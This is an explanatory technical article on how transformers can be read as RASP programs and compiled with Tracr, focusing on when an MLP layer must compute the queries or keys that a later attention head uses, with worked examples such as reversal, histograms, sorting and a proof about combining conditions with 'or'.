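# Transformer programs in which MLP layers compute the queries and keys that attention uses

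## How a transformer can be read as a program

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and processes them all in parallel, one layer after another. Large language models are transformers. Engineers normally set a transformer's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, by training it on data. Training does not produce a description of the procedure the weights carry out, but researchers have such a description for a few small transformers. In some cases they wrote a program first and derived the weights from it. In others they constrained the network during training, or simplified it afterwards, so that they could write its computation as code. These transformers do simple tasks, such as counting letters, reversing or sorting a short sequence, and checking that brackets balance.

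In many of these programs, an MLP layer computes a value at each position, such as a count, and a later attention head uses that value to choose which positions to copy from. Understanding how this works requires some knowledge of the transformer's parts and of a programming language whose operations correspond to them.

### The parts and their formulas

At every token position the network keeps a vector of $d$ numbers. The vector starts as the embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and layers pass information to each other only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays there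 unless a later layer cancels it, so a late layer can use a value that an early layer wrote.

Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position. The query describes what a position is matching against, the key is what other positions' queries match with, and the value is the content a position hands over when a match occurs. Write the residual stream as a matrix $x$ with one row per position. The queries are then the rows of $xW_Q$, the keys the rows of $xW_K$ and the values the rows of $xW_V$, where the three $W$ matrices are weights. The head's attention pattern is

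$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

with $d_k$ the length of a query or key vector. Before the softmax, row $i$ and column $j$ hold a score: the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides each by the row's total, which makes them positive weights with a sum of 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the outcome to the residual stream at position $i$.

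Only two products of these four matrices matter for what a head does. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, which presents a compiler from programs to transformer weights, follow Elhage and colleagues in writing them as

$$W_{QK} = \frac{W_Q W_K^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

so that the pattern becomes $A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^T)$ and the head adds $A\,x\,W_{OV}$ to the stream. $W_{QK}$ settles where the head looks, and $W_{OV}$ settles what it copies from there. Either matrix can change while the other stays as it is, and much of what follows depends on that separation. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns and leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so in their paper the two products read $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$.)

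The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position by itself:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_1)W_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The non-linearity does real work. Suppose one entry of the residual stream holds a number $n$ between 0 and 3, and a later step needs a 1 exactly where $n = 1$. No weighted sum of $n$ and a constant gives the outputs 0, 1, 0, 0. Three hidden units do:

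$$\mathrm{ReLU}(n) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(n-2)$$

Here $W_1$ computes the three quantities inside the ReLUs, using an entry of the stream that always holds 1 to get the constants, and $W_2$ supplies the factors 1, −2 and 1. With enough hidden units, an MLP layer can approximate almost any function of one position's vector, but it has no access to the other positions.

### RASP

Theorists had long compared recurrent neural networks, which process tokens one at a time, with finite-state machines. Transformers had no such counterpart. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed one, a small programming language called the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, or RASP. RASP is restricted to the kinds of information flow that a transformer allows. For example, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed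 number of layers.

A RASP variable, which Weiss and colleagues call an s-op, holds one value for each input position. Programs build everything else from two built-in variables, `tokens` and `indices`. On the input "hey", `tokens` holds (h, e, y) and `indices` holds (0, 1, 2).

An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already at that position. `indices + 1` gives (1, 2, 3), and `tokens == "e"` gives (false, true, false).

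To combine positions, a program first calls `select(keys, queries, condition)`. The operation compares every key with every query and returns a grid of matches, called a selector, with one row per query position and one column per key position. Take `select(indices, indices, <)` on "hey". The condition reads "key less than query", so each position selects the positions before it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} F & F & F \\ T & F & F \\ T & T & F \end{pmatrix}$$

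The order of the arguments matters here, because a reader who mistook the first argument for the query would get the positions after each token instead of those before it. The literature is not consistent about this order. An appendix of Lindner and colleagues puts the query first, although their main text does not.

The second step is `aggregate(selector, values)`, which goes through the selector row by row and averages the values in the selected columns. With the selector above and `indices + 1` as the values:

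$$\begin{pmatrix} F & F & F \\ T & F & F \\ T & T & F \end{pmatrix} \text{ applied to } (1, 2, 3) \text{ gives } (0,\ 1,\ 1.5)$$

For the last row, aggregate averages 1 and 2. The middle row has a single match, so aggregate copies the 1. The top row has no matches, so RASP fills in a default value, here 0.

Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the matches in each row. Applied to `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` on "hello", it gives (1, 1, 2, 2, 1), the number of times each letter occurs. Weiss and colleagues build it from the operations above, so it makes programs easier to write but doesn't expand what they can compute.

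| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Variable | Contents of the residual stream |
| Elementwise operation | MLP layer |
| Select | Attention pattern, which $W_{QK}$ determines |
| Aggregate | Averaging and copying through $W_{OV}$ |

The correspondence is approximate, and Lindner and colleagues qualify nearly every line of it with "roughly". A selector gives equal weight to all matches and none to anything else. Softmax can closely approximate this when the matching pairs share one high score and all others score far lower. It cannot reproduce the top row of the example, because attention weights always sum to 1. Three equally low scores would give each position a weight of one third, so the head would return 2, the average of all three values, while the program returns 0. A compiler has to work around this. RASP also lets a position use later tokens, as some transformers do, but most language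 models mask them out.

Trained heads often spread their weight unevenly, which a yes/no condition cannot express. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, therefore use a dialect in which select returns a real-valued score for each pair and aggregate takes a softmax-weighted average. They keep the three kinds of operation and the parts of the transformer they correspond to. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) keeps both of these and the yes/no condition.

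### Categories and numbers

RASP does not specify how the residual stream stores a variable. Lindner and colleagues use two encodings. A categorical variable has a finite set of possible values and gets one dimension for each, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot vector). For example, if the possible values are 0, 1 and 2, the vector for 2 is (0, 0, 1). A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds the value itself.

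The choice affects what attention can do with the variable. If the query and key are both one-hot, multiplying them through $W_{QK}$ selects the entry in the query's row and the key's column. $W_{QK}$ then works as a lookup table that can represent any yes/no condition on the query and key. For the selector on "hey", the table is the grid printed above with 1 for true and 0 for false, multiplied by a large factor to make the softmax sharp. With a factor of 100, the bottom row has scores of 100, 100 and 0, which give weights of one half, one half and almost zero.

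When queries and keys are numbers, the score for any fixed query is a linear function of the key, so it is highest at one end of the key's range. A head can easily give the highest score to the largest or smallest key, but it cannot give it to a key of 5 when keys of 4 and 6 are also present, unless an earlier step has put the number into another form.

Numbers work better than one-hot codes for averaging. The mean of the numbers 0 and 2 is 1, but the mean of their one-hot codes is (½, 0, ½), which is not the code for any number. A program that averages in one step and compares in the next may therefore need the same quantity first as a number and then as a one-hot code, and an MLP layer can convert between the two.

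### Three ways into an attention head

A head reads the residual stream through $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so an MLP layer's output can enter it as a query, key or value. An MLP-to-attention dependency exists when an earlier MLP layer computes a head's query or key. Researchers want models in which they know these dependencies in advance so that they can test interpretability tools, the methods for working out what happens inside a network. Without such models, nobody can check the tools' explanations against the truth. If a tool indicates that a head relies on some MLP layer in a model built from a program, researchers can check the program to see whether it does.

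In the RASP program for reversing a sequence, an MLP computes the queries. Weiss and colleagues write the program as a selector, `select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)`, followed by an aggregate over `tokens`. On "hey" the queries are (2, 1, 0), so the first position copies from the last, and the result is "yeh". RASP does not supply `length` as an input, so a first head attends equally to all positions and averages a variable that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, which yields one third on a three-token input. Attention cannot invert this fraction, so the MLP does so elementwise to get 3, then subtracts the index and 1 to produce the second head's queries. The order is attention, MLP, attention, which takes two layers.

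Weiss and colleagues tested whether trained transformers also need that depth. Transformers with two layers and one head per layer, trained only on examples of reversal, reached an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent on sequences of up to 100 tokens. With one layer the average fell to 23.1 per cent, and doubling the number of heads in that layer raised it only to 41.2 per cent. In a trained two-layer model, the second head's attention pattern matched the program's selector on visual inspection. The first head favoured the end of the sequence, whereas the program spreads its attention evenly, so the model had apparently found another way to compute the length. The test did not examine what the model's MLP layers computed. The results are much stronger evidence for the claim about depth than for the claim that the network learned this particular program.

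The same reversal works from the key side. `select(length - indices - 1, indices, ==)` produces the same selector, and so the same attention heatmap, on every input, but the MLP now computes the keys, at the positions the head attends to. The same value can also serve as both query and key. Weiss and colleagues compare letter counts this way with `select(hist, hist, ==)`, where `hist` is the histogram from `selector_width`. On "hello" it links h, e and o, which occur once each, and links the two l's with each other.

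When a head uses an MLP layer's output only in its values, this is not an MLP-to-attention dependency. In the earlier example, `aggregate` averaged `indices + 1` over a selector that depended only on `indices`, so the elementwise result affected what the head delivered but not which positions it attended to. Elhage and colleagues made the same distinction for one attention head feeding another: composition through queries or keys changes the later head's attention pattern, while composition through values changes only what it moves. They also describe a way to separate the cases in practice, which is to record a model's attention patterns on one run and hold them fixed on the next. Applied to an MLP layer, this means altering the layer's output while a later head's pattern stays fixed. Any change that remains in the head's output came through the values, and a change that appears only when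 the pattern can vary came through the queries or keys.

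## Deciding when a lookup needs an MLP layer first

A RASP program does not mention layers, but a reader can work out which attention heads will depend on an MLP layer by tracing the key and query of each select back to the built-in variables `tokens` and `indices`. A head can use these variables directly, as well as a one-hot value that an earlier head copied from another position. If an elementwise operation produced the key or query, the need for an MLP layer depends on the operation's inputs. A function of two variables at the same position usually needs one, as does a function of a number that an earlier head obtained by averaging. A function of a single one-hot variable does not, because $W_{QK}$ can absorb it. The values that the aggregate averages do not affect whether the lookup needs an MLP layer first.

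The table applies this to four short programs.

| Program | Input | What the MLP layer computes | Role in the later head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | "abcd" | `length - indices - 1` = (3, 2, 1, 0) | Query |
| Double histogram | "hello" | `hist` = (1, 1, 2, 2, 1) | Query and key |
| Same-token comparison | "hello" | Nothing | None |
| Running fraction of "x" | "xacx" | `is_x` = (1, 0, 0, 1) | Value |

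### Queries and keys that come from an MLP layer

In the reversal program, the query `length - indices - 1` combines two quantities at each position, so an MLP layer has to compute it. On "abcd" the queries are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The keys are the raw indices, so they don't need an MLP layer first.

This dependency belongs to the program. Reversal as a task does not require it, as a different construction shows. Let the first head attend only to the last position and copy its index, which is $n-1$ for a sequence of length $n$. For a query at position $i$, the second head can then give a key at position $k$ the score

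$$2k(n-1-i) - k^2$$

which is highest at $k = n-1-i$. On "abcd", the query at position 1 gives the four keys scores of 0, 3, 4 and 3, so the head attends to position 2, as reversal requires. Once multiplied out, every term is a product of something at the query's position ($n-1$, $i$ or a constant) and something at the key's position ($k$ or $k^2$). Both $k$ and $k^2$ are weighted sums of the entries in the one-hot index, so $W_{QK}$ can produce the score without any MLP layer. The preference for the end of the sequence in the reversal model that Weiss and colleagues trained would fit this construction, but attention patterns alone do not show which method the model used.

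The double histogram counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. On "hello" the result is (3, 3, 1, 1, 3), because h, e and o occur once each and l is the only letter that occurs twice. Slightly shortened, the end of the program in Weiss and colleagues reads:

```
same_count = select(hist, hist, ==)
same_count_reprs = same_count and select(first, True, ==)
hist2 = selector_width(same_count_reprs)
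```

The variable `first` is true where a token makes its first appearance, which on "hello" gives (T, T, T, F, T). The comparison of counts is not enough by itself. Without `first`, the program would count positions instead of distinct tokens, and each l would get a 2. (The paper prints the program twice. The listing in the appendix defines a variable `is_repr` and then uses the undefined name `isnt_repr`, but the listing in the main text is consistent.)

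Here an MLP layer computes both the query and the key. Counting takes a head followed by an MLP layer, because the head alone outputs a fraction. If the input starts with a special marker token, the fraction is $1/(w+1)$ for a count of $w$, so "hello" gives (½, ½, ⅓, ⅓, ½). A later head that used these fractions as numerical keys could favour the rarest letters or the most common ones, but it could not select a count in between. The MLP layer converts the fractions to one-hot counts, which can be compared for equality. The value of `first` also comes from an MLP layer, and the head uses it only as a key.

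The program needs two layers because it runs attention, then an MLP, then attention again, and training results are consistent with this. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on this task, and those with two layers reached an average accuracy of 99.0 per cent. Those with one layer reached 40.5 per cent, or 83.5 per cent when they had twice as many heads.

### Lookups that do not depend on one

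Counting the letters starts with a comparison of two raw inputs, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, which uses nothing from an earlier layer. For the four different letters of "hello", the lookup table in $W_{QK}$ is 4 × 4, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. When the query is an l, both l's in the word score 1 and every other letter scores 0. The sorting program begins the same way, with `<=` in place of `==`.

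A lookup can sometimes avoid an elementwise operation that appears in the program. In `select(indices, indices - 1, ==)`, each position selects the one before it. Tracr turns elementwise operations into MLP blocks, so a literal compilation would compute `indices - 1` in an MLP layer, and the attention layer would depend on its output. The programmer can avoid this by moving the subtraction into the condition, which becomes "key equals query minus 1". Both arguments are then raw indices, and the table in $W_{QK}$ has its 1s one place to the left of the diagonal. Any function of a single one-hot variable can be moved into the condition this way, because multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row, and that row can contain any values. With two one-hot variables, a matrix can only add a row for one to a row for the other, and most functions of two variables can't be written as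 such a sum.

A head can also use another head's output with no MLP layer in between. If one head copies the previous token to each position, a later select can compare those copies, which are already one-hot, with `tokens`.

The running fraction of "x" tokens is the easiest of the four programs to misread. Lindner and colleagues use it as their main example, under the name `frac_prevs`:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
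prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On "xacx", `is_x` is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the output is (1, ½, ⅓, ½). In the compiled model, an MLP layer computes `is_x` and the next attention layer uses it as a value. The select uses only `indices` as its key and query, so the attention pattern stays the same whatever the MLP layer writes, even though a diagram of the layers would look much like the one for reversal. If the programmer replaces "x" with "a" in the first line, the output on the same input becomes (0, ½, ⅓, ¼), but the attention weights don't change. The value doesn't need an MLP layer either, because the one-hot code for the token already has an entry that is 1 for "x" and 0 otherwise, and $W_{OV}$ could read that entry directly.

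One program can use MLP outputs both as values and to compute queries. To check brackets, Weiss and colleagues compute a balance at each position, the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. On "())(" the balance is (1, 0, −⅓, 0). An MLP layer marks the negative entry with a 1, and a later head averages the marks over the whole sequence. The average is above 0, so the program rejects the string. This head uses the marks only as values. The program also has to check that the balance is 0 at the end, so a second head fetches the balance from the last position with the query `length - 1`, which is 3 everywhere on this input. An MLP layer has to derive that 3 from an averaged ¼, so the second head's query depends on an MLP layer. An interpretability tool that reported only "the MLP layer matters to the attention layer" would be right about both heads but wouldn't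 show whether the MLP layer affects the values or the query.

### Two conditions in one head

RASP lets a program join selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`, and a joined selector can involve up to four variables. Weiss and colleagues need one to compute `first`. A position holds a repeat if it selects anything under

```
select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <)
```

that is, if an earlier position has the same token.

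A single head can do this lookup. $W_{QK}$ contains one table for tokens and another for indices, and each table applies to its own part of the residual stream. The score for a pair of positions is the sum of one entry from each table. With the second l of "hello" as the query, the scores are as follows.

| Key | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
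| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight that `and` requires | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight that `or` requires | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |

A key that meets both conditions scores 2, and every other key scores at most 1. Multiplying the scores by a large factor makes the softmax sharp, so the key that meets both conditions receives almost all of the attention, as `and` requires.

The first l is a harder query because it has no earlier copy. Its scores are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), and softmax would spread the attention over four positions that should get none. Lindner and colleagues solve this by placing a beginning-of-sequence token before the input and giving it a fixed score of 3/2. That is below the score of 2 for a key that meets both conditions and above every other score, so the token gets most of the attention when no key meets both. The method also works with $m$ conditions, where a full match scores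 $m$, any other key scores at most $m-1$, and the token's score is set between the two.

For `or`, the head would have to give equal weight to every key with a score of 1 or 2. A sharp softmax drops the keys with a score of 1, which satisfy only one condition. A gentler softmax does not help, because going from a score of 0 to 1 multiplies a key's weight by the same factor as going from 1 to 2. A factor close to 1 would give the four keys that `or` should select almost equal weight, but it would give nearly as much to the "o", which satisfies neither condition.

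Rewriting "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)" does not get round this, even though the two are logically equivalent. A head can negate one selector by using the negative of its score table and a lower score for the marker. Negating both selectors and adding them gives $-a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the original scores, and this selects the keys that meet neither condition. But negating that sum gives $a+b$, which is the score for `and`. Negation works on a table with only two different scores, one for selected pairs and one for the others. The sum has three, which are not reduced to a yes or a no until the softmax.

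This leaves open whether some other choice of $W_{QK}$ could produce `or`. Lindner and colleagues show in Lemma F.1 of their paper that in general none can. Call the two query variables $q_A$ and $q_B$ and the two key variables $k_A$ and $k_B$. The lemma assumes that these occupy four separate, mutually orthogonal parts of the residual stream. $W_{QK}$ may combine them freely, including the query from one condition with the key from the other, so the score has four terms:

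$$s = \alpha(q_A, k_A) + \beta(q_B, k_A) + \gamma(q_A, k_B) + \delta(q_B, k_B)$$

Suppose that, as the softmax becomes arbitrarily sharp, the head's weights approach equal weights on all keys that satisfy A or B. Then, by the lemma, either one of the conditions has the same answer for every pair, or, within each condition, all query values that select any keys select the same ones. A condition of the second kind splits into a test on the query and a test on the key, and its truth table is a matrix of rank 1. "The key is a first occurrence" has this form, but equality of tokens does not, because an "a" selects the a's and a "b" selects the b's.

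The proof relies on the fact that selected keys must tie. It has two steps:

1. Choose values of $q_B$ and $k_B$ for which B is true. Every key with this $k_B$ must then be selected, whatever its $k_A$, so all these keys need the same score. For two such keys, with values $k_A$ and $k_A'$, the terms $\gamma$ and $\delta$ cancel, which leaves $\alpha(q_A,k_A) - \alpha(q_A,k_A') = \beta(q_B,k_A') - \beta(q_B,k_A)$. The right-hand side does not contain $q_A$. The difference in $\alpha$ between any two keys is therefore the same for every $q_A$.
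2. Now choose values of $q_B$ and $k_B$ for which B is false. Among keys with this $k_B$, only A decides which ones the head should select. But the ranking of these keys depends only on differences in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither changes with $q_A$. The same keys come top for every $q_A$. A sharp softmax selects exactly the top keys, or none of them if the marker scores higher, so A has the restricted form. Swapping A and B gives the same result for B.

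(The printed proof leaves out the $\beta$ terms in the first step and so claims slightly too much there. The conclusion holds with them included.)

Lindner and colleagues list several cases that the lemma does not cover. In one, we know in advance that certain values never occur together. For example, if the possible inputs never satisfy both conditions at once, the sum never exceeds 1, so adding the conditions computes `or` correctly. In another, the two conditions share some of their variables. If they share both the key variable and the query variable, a single table can hold the combined condition. For instance, `select(indices, indices, <) or select(indices, indices, ==)` is the same as `select(indices, indices, <=)`. Lindner and colleagues leave open whether a head can compute `or` when both conditions have rank 1.

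### Writing the joint value first

When a program does need `or` on separate variables, an MLP layer can prepare the lookup. At each position it writes a joint variable, a one-hot code with one entry for every combination of two values. The entry for "token is l and index is 2" must be 1 only if both of the separate entries are 1. If those entries are $x$ and $y$, one hidden unit can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$. The head then compares one joint key with one joint query, and its table can hold any condition on all four original values, `or` included. In code,

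```
select(A, B, ==) or select(C, D, ==)
```

becomes

```
select(product(A, C), product(B, D), condition)
```

where the condition is true if A equals B or C equals D. (Lindner and colleagues give this remedy for `and`, but the snippet in their appendix pairs A with B and C with D, which would compare the wrong variables.)

The drawback of a joint variable is the space it takes up in the residual stream. Two variables with 8 values each take up 8 + 8 = 16 dimensions when stored separately and 8 × 8 = 64 as a joint variable. A third variable of the same size brings the joint version to 512. The total depends on how many joint variables the select needs. If one condition compares tokens with tokens and the other compares indices with indices, the same 64 dimensions can serve as both key and query. If the two conditions compare four different variables, the select needs two joint variables,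 or 128 dimensions. The table in $W_{QK}$ also grows, to 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries.

Often a program needs less than the full combination. Reversal depends on both length and index, but with up to 8 of each, the quantity `length - indices - 1` takes only 8 values on real inputs. The double histogram allows a similar saving. Its selector joins the comparison of counts with the condition that the key is a first occurrence, and an MLP layer can fold both into one key:

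```
select(hist if first else 0, hist, ==)
```

On "hello" the keys are now (1, 1, 2, 0, 1). Every letter in the word occurs at least once, so a key of 0 matches no query, and counting the matches gives (3, 3, 1, 1, 3) as before. With counts of up to 8, this key needs 9 dimensions, while the joint code for count and first occurrence would need 16. Weiss and colleagues use the same method to list the distinct tokens of an input by frequency. Their program subtracts 20,000 from the count for each repeat of a token, which moves the repeats to the end. This saves dimensions only in the residual stream. When Tracr compiles a function of two categorical variables, the MLP's hidden layer still encodes every pair of inputs.

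A compiler could make the joint variables automatically, since the rewriting is mechanical. Lindner and colleagues decided against it partly because the number of dimensions needed multiplies with each variable. They also wanted to keep the correspondence between each selector in a Tracr program and one attention head in the compiled model, which automatic rewriting would break by adding MLP blocks that appear nowhere in the program. A researcher who used the compiled model as ground truth and checked a tool's findings against the program would then see an MLP-to-attention dependency in the weights, but no elementwise operation in the code to account for it.

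Tracr therefore does not accept a joined selector unless its parts use the same key and query variables. This rules out even an `and` of selectors that use different variables, although a single head can compute it. The programmer has to rewrite both the double histogram and the select behind `first` before they will compile. Writing a joint variable by hand makes the resulting dependency visible in the code. Lindner and colleagues report that, after making similar changes to a few programs, they could compile solutions to all the tasks in Weiss and colleagues' paper.

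Other versions of RASP treat joined conditions differently. In the dialect of Huang and colleagues, one aggregate can take several selectors. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) uses Boolean RASP, in which every variable is true or false at each position. The condition in an attention operation can be any Boolean combination of the variables at the two positions, so a program can write `or` directly in the condition. Boolean RASP has the same expressive power as a class of transformers in which each position attends to exactly one position. That equivalence is about what the programs and transformers can compute overall, so it does not guarantee that one attention operation becomes one head with no MLP layer before it. The tracing method that works for Tracr programs would therefore be unreliable here.

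### Matching several variables without an MLP layer

A transformer can also look something up by several properties at once without joint variables. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a hand-built network that has no MLP layers and puts the variables directly into the queries and keys. The network's task is to continue a prompt by following a template. For example, the prompt might show how a passive sentence turns into a logical formula, then give a second sentence to convert.

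The program for this network is a production system, a list of rules that each have a condition and an action. Each rule becomes one attention layer. The condition determines where each position reads from, earlier or later in the sequence, and the action determines what it copies. The residual stream has a separate one-hot block for each variable, and a query or key can fill several blocks. The dot product of a query and a key equals the number of blocks on which they agree. The network divides this count by the number of blocks the query fills, and attends only to a position where the result is 1.

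One rule in the program starts from a symbol in the new question and looks for the same symbol in the example's question. It has three requirements: the two symbols are the same, the key's position lies in the example's question, and the query's position lies in the new question. The vectors contain the following:

| Block | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Own symbol | Own symbol |
| Region of the key's position | "Example's question" (constant) | Own region |
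| Region of the query's position | Own region | "New question" (constant) |

All three blocks match only if all three requirements hold. A fourth block, which every rule in this part of the program shares, checks that the network is still parsing the prompt.

The space this takes grows with the sum of the variables' sizes. The most complicated rule in the program has eight requirements besides the shared one. If each involved a variable with 8 values, separate blocks would take 64 dimensions, whereas a joint variable would take $8^8$, or nearly 17 million. Functions of a single variable need nothing extra. For instance, to find the previous position, the network forms the query with a matrix that subtracts 1 from the one-hot index. This is the same shortcut as moving a subtraction into the condition of a RASP select.

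The arrangement is an extended form of `and`, and it works for the same reason: scores add. It is still subject to Lemma F.1. The language does allow alternatives within one variable, so a rule can accept any value from a list. To choose between two different lookups, a program can use two rules in succession. When the network writes its answer and has to start a new part of the template, one rule looks for the text in the new question. If that fails, the next rule looks in the example's answer. The second lookup requires another layer rather than a larger residual stream.

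Smolensky and colleagues can leave out MLP layers because their program only copies symbols and never computes new ones from them, but their network also departs from a standard transformer in two ways. Its attention tests for an exact, full match instead of using a softmax, and if several positions pass the test, it reads from only one of them, normally the leftmost. After each write, a further non-linear step resets every block to a one-hot code. A head that reads from one position cannot take an average, so a single layer of this network could not compute the running fraction of "x" tokens or count letters as `selector_width` does. The matching scheme would also work in a softmax head with a suitable marker score, as `and` shows. But a lookup that depends on a count, such as the double histogram, would still need something to turn the head's fraction into a value that another head can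 match.

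## Compiling the program into weights

Sorting is a short example of a lookup that depends on a count. If a list has no duplicates, a token's place in the sorted list equals the number of tokens smaller than it. A program can therefore count the smaller tokens and then move each token to its place:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
sort = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
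```

For the input [30, 10, 20], `target_pos` is (2, 0, 1) and the program returns [10, 20, 30]. An MLP layer writes `target_pos`, and the second select uses it as a key.

Lindner and colleagues print the first comparison with `<=`, although their text describes a count of strictly smaller tokens. With `<=`, each token's count includes the token itself, so `target_pos` becomes (3, 1, 2). Position 0 then has no match, and no position retrieves the 30, so the output is a blank followed by 10 and 20. The library of example programs that DeepMind (2022) published with Tracr uses `<`, so the `<=` in the paper is almost certainly a misprint.

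### Steps 1 and 2: the graph and the possible values

Programmers write Tracr programs in Python. Along with the program, they give the compiler the vocabulary and the maximum input length. For this example, the vocabulary is {10, 20, 30} and the maximum length is 3.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node for each operation. It works backwards from the output, so it leaves out any line that the output does not depend on. In the sorting graph, the first select takes `tokens` as input, and `target_pos` is computed from that select. The second select takes `target_pos` and `indices` as inputs, and `sort` takes the second select and `tokens`. The edge from `target_pos` to the second select is the MLP-to-attention dependency, and it is in the graph before the compiler writes any weights.

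In the second step, Tracr lists the values that each variable can take, because a one-hot code needs one dimension per value. The lists are finite because the vocabulary and the length are limited. Here `tokens` can be 10, 20 or 30, and `indices` can be 0, 1 or 2. For any `selector_width`, Tracr lists every integer from 0 to the maximum length, so `target_pos` gets the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The value 3 never occurs, because no token is smaller than itself, so its dimension is unused but harmless.

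### Step 3: MLP blocks

Tracr then translates the nodes one at a time into MLP blocks and attention heads, without regard to the rest of the program. Lindner and colleagues designed these blocks by hand, and the compiler fills in their weights without training.

For a function of one categorical variable, the MLP is a lookup table. Take the function $2 - w$, where $w$ is `target_pos` with its four possible values. The possible results are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The table is a matrix with one row for each $w$ from 0 to 3 and one column for each result from −1 to 2. Each row has a 1 in the column for its result and 0s elsewhere, so the 1s run diagonally from the top right corner to the bottom left. Multiplying the one-hot code for $w = 0$ by this matrix picks out the top row, (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the one-hot code for 2. The ReLU leaves zeros and ones as they are, so $W_1$ can hold the whole table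 and $W_2$ only has to pass the result on.

A function of two categorical variables needs a hidden unit for every pair of values. Each unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ from two one-hot entries, as for a joint variable, and outputs 1 only for its own pair. $W_2$ then maps each pair to the function's value. For `length - indices` with inputs of up to 3 tokens, Tracr lists four lengths and three indices, so there are 12 hidden units, exactly one of which is active at any position.

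To compute a function of three or more variables, one MLP combines two variables into a pair, the next combines that pair with the third variable, and so on. The helper function for this in DeepMind's library comes with a warning that it can produce very large models, because the residual stream has to hold a one-hot code for every intermediate combination.

A numerical variable is harder to look up, because it has only one entry in the stream, whatever its value. Tracr divides the range of the number into buckets around the values it expects, and $W_2$ assigns an output to each bucket. Two ReLU units are enough to make the edge of a bucket. The expression

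$$s_\theta(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(L(x-\theta)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(L(x-\theta)-1)$$

is 0 up to the threshold $\theta$ and 1 from $\theta + 1/L$ onwards. If $L$ is large, the rise between them is steep.

The conversion that sorting needs shows how these steps make a category. A head that counts up to three matches outputs 1, ½, ⅓ or ¼, which stand for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Thresholds halfway between neighbouring fractions lie at 3/4, 5/12 and 7/24. The entry for "the count is 2" can then be

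$$s_{7/24}(x) - s_{5/12}(x)$$

which is 1 when $x$ is ⅓ and 0 for the other three fractions. The entries for the other counts work in the same way.

Long inputs make this harder because the fractions get closer together. ⅓ and ¼ are 0.083 apart, but 1/20 and 1/21 are only 0.0024 apart, so telling 19 matches from 20 takes much steeper steps. Tracr's `mlp_exactness` setting controls the sharpness of its MLPs and defaults to 100. Higher values approximate the function better in theory, but according to the notes in the code, values above 100 are inadvisable because very large weights cause numerical errors.

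### Step 3: attention blocks

For each select, Tracr fills a matrix $\tilde W_{QK}$ with a 1 for every pair of query value and key value that meets the condition, and a 0 for every other pair. It then adds a term for the beginning-of-sequence token, the marker at the start of every input, and scales the result:

$$W_{QK} = T^{-1}\left(\tilde W_{QK} + W_{BOS}\right), \qquad W_{BOS} = \beta\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{bos}}^T$$

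The vector $x_{\text{one}}$ points along the dimension of the residual stream that holds a 1 at every position, and $x_{\text{bos}}$ points along the dimension that holds a 1 only at the marker. Every query therefore adds $\beta$ to the marker's score and leaves the other keys' scores unchanged. $T$ is the softmax temperature, and its inverse $T^{-1}$ is 100 by default. After scaling, a matching key has a score of 100, a non-matching key has 0, and the marker has $100\beta$.

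An ordinary aggregate uses $\beta = ½$, which puts the marker halfway between a match and a non-match. Suppose that one of $n$ tokens matches. The marker then receives the weight

$$\frac{e^{50}}{e^{100} + e^{50} + (n-1)} \approx e^{-50} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}$$

and each token that does not match receives about $e^{-100}$. Neither is large enough to affect the result at the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. If no token matches, the marker's 50 is the highest score, and the marker takes nearly all the attention. Tracr sets $W_{OV}$ so that the marker contributes nothing to the output of an ordinary aggregate. The head then writes zeros, which stand for the number 0 or, in a categorical variable, for a blank.

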